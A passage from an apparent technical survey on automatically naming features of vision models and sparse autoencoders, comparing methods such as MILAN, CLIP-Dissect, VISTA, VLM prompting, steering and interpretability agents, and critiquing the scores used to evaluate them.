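*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which replaces the word list with a captioning model. This lets it describe concepts that a single word cannot express, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" for one neuron. The model takes a neuron's 15 most activating images, with the active regions marked, and generates up to 50 short candidate phrases. MILAN then ranks these with the same kind of formula as CLIP-Dissect, which lowers the score of phrases that would suit any neuron.

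Existing caption datasets describe whole scenes, so Hernandez and colleagues had to collect their own training data. Three people described each of about 20,000 neurons from seven models, producing some 60,000 descriptions. Each description took about 30 seconds and cost 8 cents, which adds up to 500 hours of work and $4,800 before any platform fees.

On networks left out of the training data, MILAN's phrases agreed with the human descriptions better than Network Dissection's names did, with BERTScores of 0.31 to 0.38 against 0.21 to 0.25. The human descriptions scored only 0.17 to 0.27 against one another. MILAN's phrases average 2.7 words, compared with about 4.5 for the human ones, and short, common phrases probably have more in common with a varied set of answers, so its higher scores don't mean that it describes neurons better than people do.

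MILAN's phrases were still useful for finding neurons to remove. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner, and tested it on photographs printed with random class names. They searched the phrases for "text", "word" and "letter" and found 300 matching neurons out of 1,024. Removing 13 of these raised accuracy on the test photographs by 4.9 points. When they chose how many to remove without using photographs of this kind, the gain was 3.1 points. Removing neurons without regard to their phrases raised accuracy by less than one point.

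Other researchers can reuse the descriptions, as Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) did in *DeViL* to train a newer captioner. Its average BERTScore was 0.382, compared with 0.362 for MILAN, so the newer captioner made little difference with the same training data.

### Borrowing the names of a language model's features

Researchers have already trained SAEs on the text activations of several language models and published descriptions of the features. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, reuse these names for images. Their method, VISTA, works on a VLM in which a small linear layer, the projector, converts the vectors from a vision model into inputs for a language model. They train only the projector, and they add a second term to its usual loss:

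L = L_text + average of ‖SAE(e) − e‖²

The first term rewards correct answers about the image. In the second, e is the activation for an image patch inside the language model, and SAE(e) is the text SAE's reconstruction of it. The average runs over the patches and the language model's first five layers. An activation that the SAE reconstructs well must be close to a combination of features that already have names.

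Suppose the text SAE has only two features, "dog" with the direction (1, 0, 0) and "grass" with the direction (0, 1, 0). It rebuilds a patch activation of (2, 1, 1) as (2, 1, 0), an error of 1. Training pushes the projector to shrink the third number. This makes the patch easier to interpret if that number was noise, but if it stood for a visual property that the text SAE has no feature for, VISTA may remove the property instead of naming it.

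The main measure is the matching rate. For each image, a VLM checks the names of the three most active features at each layer. The layer counts as a match if at least one name describes something visible in the image. With DINOv2 as the vision model and the small language model Gemma-2-2B, the added term roughly tripled the rate on average. Kravets and colleagues also report a rate of 0.63 on images like those in the training data and 0.58 on sketches, paintings and other unfamiliar styles.

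A rate of 0.63 could arise even if each name had only a 28% chance of being right, because at least one of three independent names would then be right 1 − 0.72³ = 63% of the time. Vague names also match many images. One feature's description, "building structure and layout", would be true of a large share of street photographs.

Steering gives stronger support. Kravets and colleagues took 100 photographs, added or subtracted a named direction in the patches showing one object, and asked the VLM to describe the picture. A language model scored the description 2 if the object had changed as intended with no invented details, 1 if it had changed but the description included invented details, and 0 if the change had failed. VISTA averaged 1.43 for removing objects and 1.46 for replacing them, compared with 0.22 and 0.06 for a projector trained without the extra term.

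When a feature's name matched an object in the image, the patch where the feature was most active lay on that object 93% of the time with DINOv2 as the vision model, but only 20% with CLIP. With DINOv2, the extra term lowered the VLM's question-answering accuracy on one benchmark from 43.5% to 42.1% for Gemma-2-2B, but raised it from 41.0% to 51.6% for a larger LLaMA model.

VISTA names what a language model receives from a vision model, after training the connection between them. It doesn't name the features an SAE discovered inside the vision model, so it cannot replace the other methods for naming those features.

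### How the wrong word gets chosen

The right word may be missing from the list. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much this matters by naming the output neurons of ResNet-50 with different lists. They used a language model to compare each chosen name with the true class name, where 1 means identical:

| Word list | Average similarity to the true name |
|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 words | 0.47 |
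| 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

The short list did best because it contained every correct answer. Nobody has such a list for the hidden layers, where names matter most.

Rao and colleagues tried the opposite and deleted a correct word from the vocabulary. Two features had been named "bridge". Without that word, they were named "prague" and "lisbon", apparently because Prague has a famous arch bridge and Lisbon has a famous suspension bridge. A person reading these names would think the model recognised cities.

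The bridge features also show that a feature can get a broad name when the list lacks a precise one. One was active on arch bridges and the other on suspension bridges, but the list contained only single words. When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge", each feature got the more precise name. A program can find many of these cases by listing the names it has given to more than one feature. Features that share a name may be duplicates, or the list may need a narrower term. VISTA has the same weakness, because Kravets and colleagues expect rare visual concepts to activate broader text features.

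Names can also reflect CLIP's associations. CLIP-Dissect named one early neuron "zebra" when it probably responds to stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably responds to blue. Human annotators made the "underwater" mistake too. CLIP-Dissect failed to identify a third neuron's response to white backgrounds because it doesn't use information about where the neuron is active.

The same associations sometimes lead to the correct name. Oikarinen and Weng ran their method on a set of images that contained no dogs or birds, and it still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. CLIP must have scored those pictures as slightly heron-like, and the neurons responded similarly. A correct name found this way is weak evidence that the highly activating images show the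 concept.

When CLIP is the model under study, an odd association may come from the feature rather than the naming method. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains a version of CLIP whose features respond to both images and words, and names each feature by the words that activate it most. One feature is active on images of British currency, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly names of cities. A person had to recognise that "British" describes both the images and the words.

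Finally, a program that always picks the highest-scoring word will return one even if none fits. CLIP-Dissect named a neuron "music" when people could not interpret it. One of the ten features in the bird classifier was named "clic". MILAN, which does not choose from a list, can also give descriptions that don't fit. It called a feature for sea life "similar color patterns" and wrote "noodle dishes" for a set of images that included brass instruments.

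### When to leave a feature unnamed

The best score among 20,000 words can be fairly high by chance. The CLIP model that Rao and colleagues used for their survey has vectors of 1,024 numbers. If word vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and one word would typically be about 1 / √1024 = 0.03, but the best of 20,000 words would reach about 0.13. Real word vectors are not evenly spread, so researchers need to measure the chance level with their own word list.

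Oikarinen and Weng used human ratings to set their cut-off for accepting a name. Two people rated the names of 500 neurons, giving 1 point if the name fitted most of the neuron's top ten images, 0.5 if it fitted about half, and 0 otherwise. The cut-off was the lowest matching score at which the accepted names averaged 0.75. It left 30% of the neurons in one network and 22% in another without a name. The rejected names still averaged 0.53, so many of them were usable. The ratings cover only each neuron's top ten images.

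A safer rule is to give a feature a name only if it meets three conditions:

1. The best match scores higher than 99% of random directions do with the same list. For CLIP-Dissect, randomly shuffling a neuron's activations among the images serves the same purpose.
2. In a sample of names with similar scores, raters accept most of them.
3. The name passes the detection test on images reserved for that purpose, including difficult negatives such as striped shirts for "zebra".

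If all 8,192 features of an SAE were meaningless, about 82 would still meet the first condition, so the other two are necessary. Features that fail should stay in the catalogue as "unnamed", with their images, so that someone can return to them with a better list.

Strict checks can leave few names. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the matching method of Rao and colleagues with a validity check, and one of its SAEs had only 140 valid concepts. By contrast, *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) generates a fixed vocabulary of 25 concepts for each class and filters the candidates with CLIP. If a class still has too few after several rounds, the program turns the filter off, so every class gets 25 concepts whether or not CLIP supports them.

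### Where the work has gone

Matching takes minutes, but each method relies on work that somebody did earlier or that a new subject will require:

| Method | Work done beforehand | Work needed for a new subject |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | People labelled the pixels of five datasets | New masks, or a segmentation model that knows the subject |
| CLIP-Dissect and Discover-then-Name | Training CLIP on images with text | A list of specialist terms, and possibly a specialist CLIP |
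| MILAN | People wrote about 60,000 descriptions | More descriptions if the images are very different |
| VISTA | Researchers trained and labelled a text SAE | A text SAE with features for the subject |

A language model can do the labelling for VISTA, but Kravets and colleagues estimate that relabelling the features of Gemma-2-2B alone would take about half a million requests.

Whether the earlier work saves time depends on how often people reuse it. At two minutes per feature, the 500 hours spent on MILAN's training data would have been enough to name 15,000 features by hand, slightly more than one large SAE contains. Sharing the data among several models can easily save more time than the data took to collect, but a laboratory with one classifier of leaf diseases might do better to name its features directly. A list of common English words requires no new labour, but it probably lacks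 the names of most leaf diseases, and a plant pathologist would have to add them before any program could choose one.

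## Naming concepts with vision-language models

A VLM can name a feature without choosing from a list. A program shows it images that activate the feature and prompts it to name what they have in common, so the answer can be "arch bridge" even if nobody put that phrase in a vocabulary. But the VLM usually has no other information about the feature, so the name depends heavily on which images the program shows.

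Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, showed GPT-4V a single grid of small images for each neuron. They took the 50 images with the highest activations and kept the 36 closest together in CLIP's vector space. They tested 100 output neurons of ResNet50 and counted 99 as interpretable. Some names were exactly right, such as "goldfish". But GPT-4V gave the neurons for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads the same name, "sharks". It named the neuron for the tench, a freshwater fish, "people holding fish", presumably because anglers often pose with their catch.

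Keeping only similar images makes a feature easier to name, but it can hide polysemanticity. If a feature is active on teapots and tree bark, the filter may remove every image of bark before the rest go to the VLM. GPT-4V tended to refuse to name a concept when the images had no obvious one in common, which is more useful than an invented name.

Hoang and colleagues checked each name against near misses. For "golden retriever", a language model might suggest another breed, and an image generator would then draw both. The score is calculated like the AUC in *CoSy*, but with images of the near misses instead of ordinary photographs. "NFL team merchandise" scored 0.984, with tennis merchandise among the near misses. This test can catch a name that gives the wrong breed of dog, but it is poor at catching names that are too broad. The near misses for "sharks" would be other sea creatures, and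 a tiger shark neuron would probably respond more strongly to almost any shark than to those.

### Comparing the choices on faces, tissue and satellite images

Meissen and colleagues tested the main choices separately. Besides computer-generated faces, they used microscope images of head and neck tumours and satellite images of ten European countries. They trained an SAE for each dataset, with 512 features for faces and satellite images and 768 for tissue. Their procedure for each feature was:

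1. Select images on which the feature is active.
2. Select images on which it is inactive, for contrast.
3. Arrange both groups and send them to GPT-4.1.
4. Ask for the one visual concept that is present in the first group and missing from the second, with a reason and a short label.
5. Calculate the detection score of the label on new images.

The tables below give average detection scores in percent. Random answers would score about 50. Differences of less than about 0.6 points for faces, 0.9 for tissue and 0.5 for satellite images could be due to chance.

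| Number of examples | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 57.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| 8 | 59.3 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| 16 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| 24 | 60.9 | 68.1 | 69.7 |

The names for faces were no better than guesses when they were based on one example. A single portrait shows hair, clothes, an expression and a background, and any of these could be the concept. Eight examples gave most of the improvement on all three datasets, so someone who pays for each image could stop at eight.

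The best image layout depended on the dataset. For faces, two grids, one with the concept and one without, scored 59.9, while sending every image separately scored 56.1. Separate images scored higher than two grids for tissue (69.6 against 67.9) and satellite images (71.1 against 69.4). Meissen and colleagues explain that the faces are aligned, so a feature such as the mouth is easy to compare across a grid. Satellite images have no such matching positions. The layout mattered more for Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, which scored 59.0 on faces with two grids and 50.5 with separate images.

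### Why the most strongly activating images can mislead

The researchers also varied how strongly the example images had to activate the feature. In this table, "Top 20%" means that the program took all images that activate the feature and drew at random from the fifth that activate it most strongly.

| Examples drawn from | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
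| Top 60% | 61.2 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| Top 50% | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Top 20% | 65.0 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| Top 10% | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Only the most active images | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

On the two real datasets, using only the most active images lowered the score by about six points compared with the best setting. One reason is that these images are often outliers. Meissen and colleagues describe a feature for hypochromasia, where tissue takes up little stain. The feature may be most active on empty slides, which have no tissue to stain. A VLM that receives only those slides is likely to answer "blank background". The most active images also tend to resemble one another, so the VLM has more shared properties to choose from.

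Computer-generated faces contain few such outliers, so strong activations did less harm there. Hoang and colleagues' selection method, which picks similar images from the most active ones, scored 64.2 on faces, 63.5 on tissue and 64.5 on satellite images. It therefore has the same weakness on real data, even though this comparison added inactive images that the original method did not use.

### Which images to use for contrast

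Inactive images can rule out properties that appear throughout a dataset. If every portrait shows a person facing the camera, a VLM given no contrast images might name the concept "facing the camera".

| Contrast images | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest neighbours, by the model's activations | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
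| Nearest neighbours, by the set of active concepts | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

To find a nearest neighbour for each active image, the program moves the activation along the concept's direction until the concept is inactive, then searches for the real image closest to the result. With GPT-4.1, using these neighbours worked worse than using no contrast images. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images differing in only one concept are rare. The nearest match for a man with a beard might be clean-shaven but also older and outdoors. Random images differ in even more ways, but those differences vary from one image to the next, while nearly all of them lack the beard. The target activation is also in the upper part of the inactive range, so some neighbours may still show a faint version of the concept.

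Counterfactual images avoid the search because a diffusion model draws the same activation twice, once with the concept strengthened and once with it weakened. This worked for faces, where the model can remove glasses or a hat and leave the rest of the image unchanged. But many concepts in the other two datasets fill the whole image, such as "open water" or "dense cellular architecture". What should replace the water is unclear, and any replacement will change much more than one property. On tissue, counterfactuals scored 60.5, about seven points lower than using no contrast images.

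Even on faces, the case for using counterfactuals is weak. They scored 1.3 points higher than random images with GPT-4.1 but 2.2 points lower with Qwen3-VL, and the diffusion model for faces took about three and a half days to train on four A100 GPUs. Random inactive images require no extra training, and using them scored higher than using no contrast images in every column, although the difference for tissue could be due to chance.

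Different image selections do well on different features. Across the 512 face features, the scores from random and counterfactual images had a correlation of only 0.45. Taking the better of the two names for each feature raised the average to 72.1. This average is slightly optimistic, because the same scores were used to choose the better name and to evaluate it. Two names from different random samples might provide some of the same benefit with less work. For 281 of the features, neither name reached 0.75.

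### Adding a feature to a blank image

All these methods depend on finding the right photographs. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* describes a way to do without them. It applies to vision models that are already part of a VLM, where a vision encoder turns the image into activations and a language model reads those activations. The researchers feed the encoder a plain white image and change the activation h of every patch in one layer:

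h′ = h + αwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and α sets how strongly it is added. The VLM is told that the image highlights a visual or semantic element and asked to describe it in one sentence. If the VLM describes stripes, they must have come from the added direction, because the image contains nothing else.

The study used SAEs with 8,192 features for the encoders of two VLMs, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. It compared steering with the usual method of showing the VLM the five images that activate a feature most strongly. The images had either heat maps or masks that hid the inactive patches. A combined method showed the VLM the five images while adding the feature to their activations.

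The AUC in the next table compares images generated from the name with ordinary photographs, as in *CoSy*. "Activation" is the average activation on the generated images.

| Name based on | Gemma 3: AUC | Gemma 3: activation | Gemma 3: IoU | InternVL3: AUC | InternVL3: activation | InternVL3: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.211 | 0.655 | 0.141 | 0.220 |
| Five images, masks | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.211 | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.224 |
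| Five images, heat maps | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.198 | 0.775 | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Combined, masks | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.216 | 0.823 | 0.254 | 0.228 |
| Combined, heat maps | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.203 | 0.833 | 0.252 | 0.203 |

Steering alone produced weaker names than the images did, but the names still depended on the feature. With random directions of the same length, AUC was 0.44 and activation fell almost to zero. Steering did better in a later layer of Gemma 3, where its AUC of 0.773 was close to the 0.782 for masked images. The combined method had the highest AUC in both layers and both VLMs. It uses about the same resources as showing the images alone, so it is the better choice where available.

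Names also improved, as measured by both AUC and activation, when Gemma 3's language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters with the encoder unchanged. However, given the white image with no feature added, the largest model wrongly described a stylised bird in flight, while the two smaller models described a blank white space. Anyone who uses steering should first record the model's description of the image with no feature added, and distrust names that resemble it.

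Steering requires a language model that can take the encoder's activations as input. DINOv3 doesn't come with one, so researchers would first have to connect it to one, as Kravets and colleagues did for DINOv2.

### Using agreement between two names as a filter

Even when steering produces poor names, they can help show which names from the top images are good. The researchers measured how similar in meaning each steering name was to the name from the top images. For both VLMs, the more similar the two names were, the better the name from the images scored on AUC and activation. This makes sense because the two methods use different evidence, so a coincidence in the top images, such as a bird in every photograph, doesn't affect the name that steering produces from a white image.

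Sorting thousands of names by agreement takes little compute, since steering needs only one short run per feature. A person could begin with the features on which the names disagree most. But disagreement may only mean that steering failed, so it is a reason to check a name rather than to reject it. Agreement doesn't prove that a name is right, because the same language model wrote both names and could make the same mistake twice.

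For a catalogue of Gemma 3's features, the researchers ranked the three candidate names for each feature on every score and kept the one with the best total. They then dropped features whose best name had an IoU below 0.2 or an activation below 0.3, which left about 5,000 of the 7,690 working features. The combined method produced the best name most often. Steering alone did so about as often as the top images alone, and it was useful for simple properties such as textures.

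### Backgrounds that turn into animals

One feature in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* is active on blossoming branches. From the top images, the VLM generated "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", which includes a bird that happened to be in the photographs. Steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries, which gets the branches right but has berries instead of blossoms. The combined method produced the best name of the three, "Flowering tree branch".

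To see how common this mistake was, the researchers examined the 300 features on which steering and the top images differed most in IoU. They counted the cases where steering described a background and another method described an animal:

| Method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five images, heat maps | 125 | 125 |
| Combined, heat maps | 116 | 117 |
| Five images, masks | 23 | 19 |
| Combined, masks | 12 | 13 |

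125 of the 300 features is 41.7%, although the paper misprints this as 47.7% for Gemma 3. The researchers chose cases where the methods disagreed strongly and treated the steering name as correct, so this percentage is not the error rate for all features.

Masks reduced the problem far more than steering did, because they hide the bird while a heat map leaves it visible. But masks had lower AUCs than heat maps, especially for Gemma 3. Part of that difference may come from the test, since a picture generated from "bird perched on a branch" also contains a branch and can strongly activate a branch feature even though the name is wrong. AUC is therefore a poor basis for choosing between masks and heat maps when a conspicuous object is in front of the real concept.

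Some indication of where the feature activates is still worth including. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that heat maps typically raised F1 by about 0.2 in early results. The most practical solution is to ask the vision-language model for one name from heat maps and another from masked images, and to inspect the feature if only one of the names mentions an animal or a person.

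### Reconstructing the image with the feature turned up or down

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, start from a real photograph rather than a blank image, so that a person can see what steering changes. They change the feature's activation in the same way as DiDAE, but only on the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80% of that activation, and then use an existing decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture. For one feature, the images that activated it most suggested pale tail feathers, but also a raised tail or a bird in flight. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, which pointed to colour as the concept.

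To test the value of these pictures, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra an explanation of a feature and two similar new images. It had to choose the image on which the feature was more active, so guessing would be right half the time. The explanation was either a sentence or a set of example images. These are the percentages of correct answers for DINOv3, with 1,000 features per dataset:

| Explanation | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
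|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence written from the top images | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Low-activation images helped much more than reconstructions, adding 6.7 points on birds compared with 1.9. This agrees with Meissen and colleagues' results for random contrast images, and such images need no decoder. Reconstructions added a little more on birds and cars, where the features represent finer details, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

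The last four rows involve no names, because GPT-5.6 Terra compared the example images directly with the new ones. In a smaller test on 200 bird features, it first wrote a sentence describing each feature, then judged the new images from that sentence alone. Accuracy was 62.9% when the sentence was based on the top images, 67.3% when low-activation images were added, and 67.1% when reconstructions were added too, so the reconstructions did not improve the names once low-activation images were available. Using all the images directly gave 72.9%, so a catalogue should keep some example images next to each name.

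When the researchers passed the reconstructed pictures back through the encoder, the feature had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. The pictures might be more useful to a VLM if the failures were removed first.

### Agents that run their own experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) lets the VLM choose its own inputs, which researchers fix in advance in the methods so far. The system, MAIA, can look up images that highly activate a neuron, generate new images from text, edit existing ones, and measure how the neuron responds. For a neuron whose top images all show red fire engines, it could generate a red apple and a yellow fire engine and compare the activations. On several models and a set of artificial neurons with known meanings, MAIA's descriptions were comparable to those of human experts.

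MAIA is expensive to run. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran it with GPT-4o, at a cost of about $65 for 100 neurons of ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 neurons of a vision transformer. At those prices, 8,192 features would cost between about $5,300 and $9,500. The first run produced no description for about 10 of the ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the vision transformer neurons. Three open VLMs of the time could not run MAIA because they wrote code that did not work, lost track of the images in long prompts, and accepted only one image at a time.

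Later systems removed some of these obstacles. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduced SAIA, which builds on MAIA's tools. SAIA can reuse results from earlier experiments in new code and display text and images in any format. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a compact version of MAIA on local VLMs to label SAE features. The agent is prompted to run small experiments, with one to three generated or edited images at a time, and has to give a description and a short label after 25 rounds.

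*LINE* uses a fixed loop instead of a free choice of experiments, and its language model never receives an image. The program starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names and the neuron's average activation on generated pictures of each. In each round, the language model proposes a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the program adds the concept's average activation to the scoreboard. After ten rounds, the language model tries to summarise the best three concepts in a broader one, which might be "red fruit" if "strawberry" and "cherry" both score well. In one case, the loop began with "pool table" and moved to "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more strongly.

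For ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, *LINE* reached an AUC of 0.97 on generated images, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. But *LINE* has an advantage on this test because it also searches with generated images. On real images, the correlation between the neuron's activation and how well SigLIP matched the image to the name was only about 0.08 for *LINE* and about 0.03 for CLIP-Dissect. For the two networks trained on photographs of places, an older method, Describe-and-Dissect, had a higher correlation than *LINE*. The search can also choose a name that is too narrow, such as "poodle" for a feature that responds to all dogs.

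Agents are most useful for features whose names are still uncertain after simpler methods have been tried. If the candidates are "red" and "fire engine", a few generated images may show which is right, and that is reasonable to pay about a dollar for. Running an agent on every feature would spend most of the money on names that a single request could have supplied.

### A default procedure and signs that it is failing

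No setting was best on every dataset, but these choices are a reasonable start for ordinary photographs:

1. Reserve some images for testing, and use the rest for naming.
2. Draw 24 images at random from the more active half of those on which the feature is active.
3. Add 24 random images on which it is inactive.
4. Send the images separately, or in two grids if they are aligned like passport photographs.
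5. If the feature has a location, ask for one name with heat maps and another with masks.
6. Ask for a specific phrase, and allow the answer "no common pattern".
7. If the encoder belongs to a VLM, use the combined method and compare its name with the one from steering alone.
8. Calculate the detection score on the reserved images.

In their prompts for grids, Meissen and colleagues asked for the main concept and "not small details". That instruction may not suit features such as the edges of petals, so the prompt is worth trying without it.

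Testing uses more images than naming. An image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 64 tokens, so the 48 images for naming a feature take about 3,100 tokens, and a detection test with 200 images takes 12,800. For 8,192 features, naming each one once takes about 25 million tokens, and testing the names takes about 105 million.

| Sign of failure | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Several features have the same name | The names are too broad | A second request that compares those features with each other |
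| The name mentions an animal, but the heat map marks the background | A conspicuous object in most of the images | Masked images |
| The name changes with each new sample | Too few images, or a polysemantic feature | More images, or a separate name for each group of similar images |
| The examples look empty or blurred | Outliers among the strongest activations | Images with moderate activations |
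| The same phrase appears for unrelated features | A stock answer from the VLM | A comparison with its answers for random images or a blank one |

Blurred examples sometimes reflect what a feature detects. One tissue feature was named "Blurred tissue architecture" and scored 0.95, so it probably does respond to poor image quality.

A low average score is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the features rather than the naming procedure. To tell which, researchers can include a few concepts whose names they already know, such as eyeglasses or beards, and run them through the same procedure. If the VLM names these correctly, the remaining failures are more likely to come from features that have no simple name.

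## Whether the scores can be trusted

Researchers can test a score on cases where they know roughly what the result should be. For example, random features should score far lower than trained ones, and scores should match people's judgments of the same images. Several recent studies ran such checks, and some widely used scores failed them.

### A simulation score for image patches

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the simulation score from text to parts of images. A language model can't read an image patch, so they first turned the patches into captions. For each feature, the procedure works like this:

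1. Take the ten images on which the feature is most active on average, and divide each into a 4 × 4 grid. The VLM LLaVA 1.5 describes the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
2. Give the language model Gemma the captions for five of these images, with the feature's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10. Gemma writes one sentence about what the feature responds to.
3. Give Gemma that sentence and the captions for the other five images and five random ones. It predicts the activation in each of the 160 squares.
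4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

They then recruited 21 people to do the same task with the images themselves. Five gave no description or a very vague one, which left 16. The test covered two features of an SAE trained on bird photographs, one for branches and one for water. For each feature, participants saw five photographs with a low, medium or high activation marked on every square, and described the concept. They then marked the squares of ten new photographs. The whole task took 25 minutes on average.

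The feature was inactive everywhere in six of the 20 new photographs, so no correlation could be calculated for them. For the other 14, the scores from people and from Gemma correlated at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be weak or strong. The study compares photographs, but researchers would use the score to compare features. It includes only two features, and almost everyone can name both, so it can't show whether an incomprehensible feature would score lower.

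A separate check supports the method more clearly. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the squares, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. The language model's size mattered less. Versions of Gemma 4 with 4, 12 and 26 billion parameters scored 0.33, 0.35 and 0.33, though an even smaller version scored only 0.20.

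### What the captions can distort

LLaVA captions each square in isolation. A brown, rough fragment could be bark or feathers, and the caption may name the wrong one. A concept that depends on two neighbouring squares, such as the gap between two objects that almost touch, may not appear in any caption.

The program averages the feature's activation over each square, which causes another problem for small concepts. Suppose a square covers 16 of the vision model's own patches, and a bird's eye activates the feature at strength 8 in just one of them. The average is 0.5, so the square seems almost inactive.

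The captions can also mislead the model that writes the name. In one published example, Gemma described a feature as responding to green vegetation. Its activation was 5 on a square with a caption about lush grass, but 6 on one with a caption about blue sky and white clouds. The feature may respond to any background behind a bird, or the caption may have left out leaves in front of the sky. The name still scored 0.76, far above the average for any of the SAEs in the study.

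Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captions lose visual information and that most of the resulting names are rather generic. They add that recent VLMs could do both tasks directly from the images, which would avoid these distortions.

### Why the common measures disagree

The main experiment covered three vision models (DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on labelled images, and SigLIP), three datasets (birds, 100 ImageNet classes, and the object photographs of Caltech 101) and three types of SAE. For each of the 27 combinations, Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the simulation score for up to 200 of the most active features and compared its average with six other measures. Few pairs of measures correlated more than moderately, and neither of the two designed to capture interpretability correlated strongly with any other measure.

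One of those two is the simulation score. The other is the monosemanticity score, which Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced to measure whether a feature responds to similar images:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / N(N − 1)

The sum runs over all pairs of different images in a set of N and doesn't use any names. Here aₙ is the feature's activation on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m according to a separate vision model.

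These averages, calculated from the published results, show that the two scores rank the SAEs differently. The original type uses the simple penalty on activations, and the matching pursuit type picks 100 features one at a time, always choosing the one that best fits what remains to be rebuilt.

| Type of SAE | Features active on a patch | Variation accounted for | Simulation score | Monosemanticity score |
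|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 96% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 94% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

All three types reconstruct the activations about equally well, but their simulation scores differ by more than a factor of four. Reconstruction quality therefore poorly predicts whether anyone can name the features.

The monosemanticity scores follow the share of active features because the formula divides by the number of all pairs, including those with an inactive image. If a feature is fully active on ten identical images out of 1,000 and inactive on the rest, its score is 90 / 999,000, or about 0.0001. Dividing by the sum of the weights aₙaₘ instead would give 1. Pach and colleagues report scores of up to 1.00 for sparse features, so they presumably divided by that sum, although their printed formula does not. Chiaburu and colleagues used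 the formula as printed, so their very low scores partly reflect how rarely the features are active.

They also measured image similarity with a different model for each vision model they studied, which makes the scores harder to compare. Another measure, the share of feature pairs that are ever active on the same image, equalled 1.0000 in 23 of the 27 combinations, so it varied too little to correlate with much. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how researchers calculated the measures rather than from interpretability.

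The SAEs were also unusual. Two of the three types had 20% or 50% of their 12,288 features active on every patch, thousands in total, whereas many SAEs use a few dozen. The results still show that researchers can't substitute one of these measures for another, but they are weak evidence that SAE features in general are hard to interpret.

### Matching features to human annotations

Klotz and colleagues compare features with labels that people have already assigned to photographs. The labels are the 312 attributes in CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, and the 80 object categories in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. A feature counts as present in an image if its activation is above zero. For each label, a program calculates F1 between the images with the label and the images with each feature, then picks the feature with the highest score.

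A single feature may match badly because of feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one human concept among several narrower features. Here is a small example with eight images:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Feature A | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Feature B | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
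| A or B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Feature A is active on two of the four images with the attribute and on no others, so its F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.67. Feature B is also active on two of the four, but it is active on image 5 too, which lacks the attribute, so its F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57. Joined by "or", the two features cover all four images and wrongly include only image 5, so F1 rises to 2 × 4 / (5 + 4) = 0.89.

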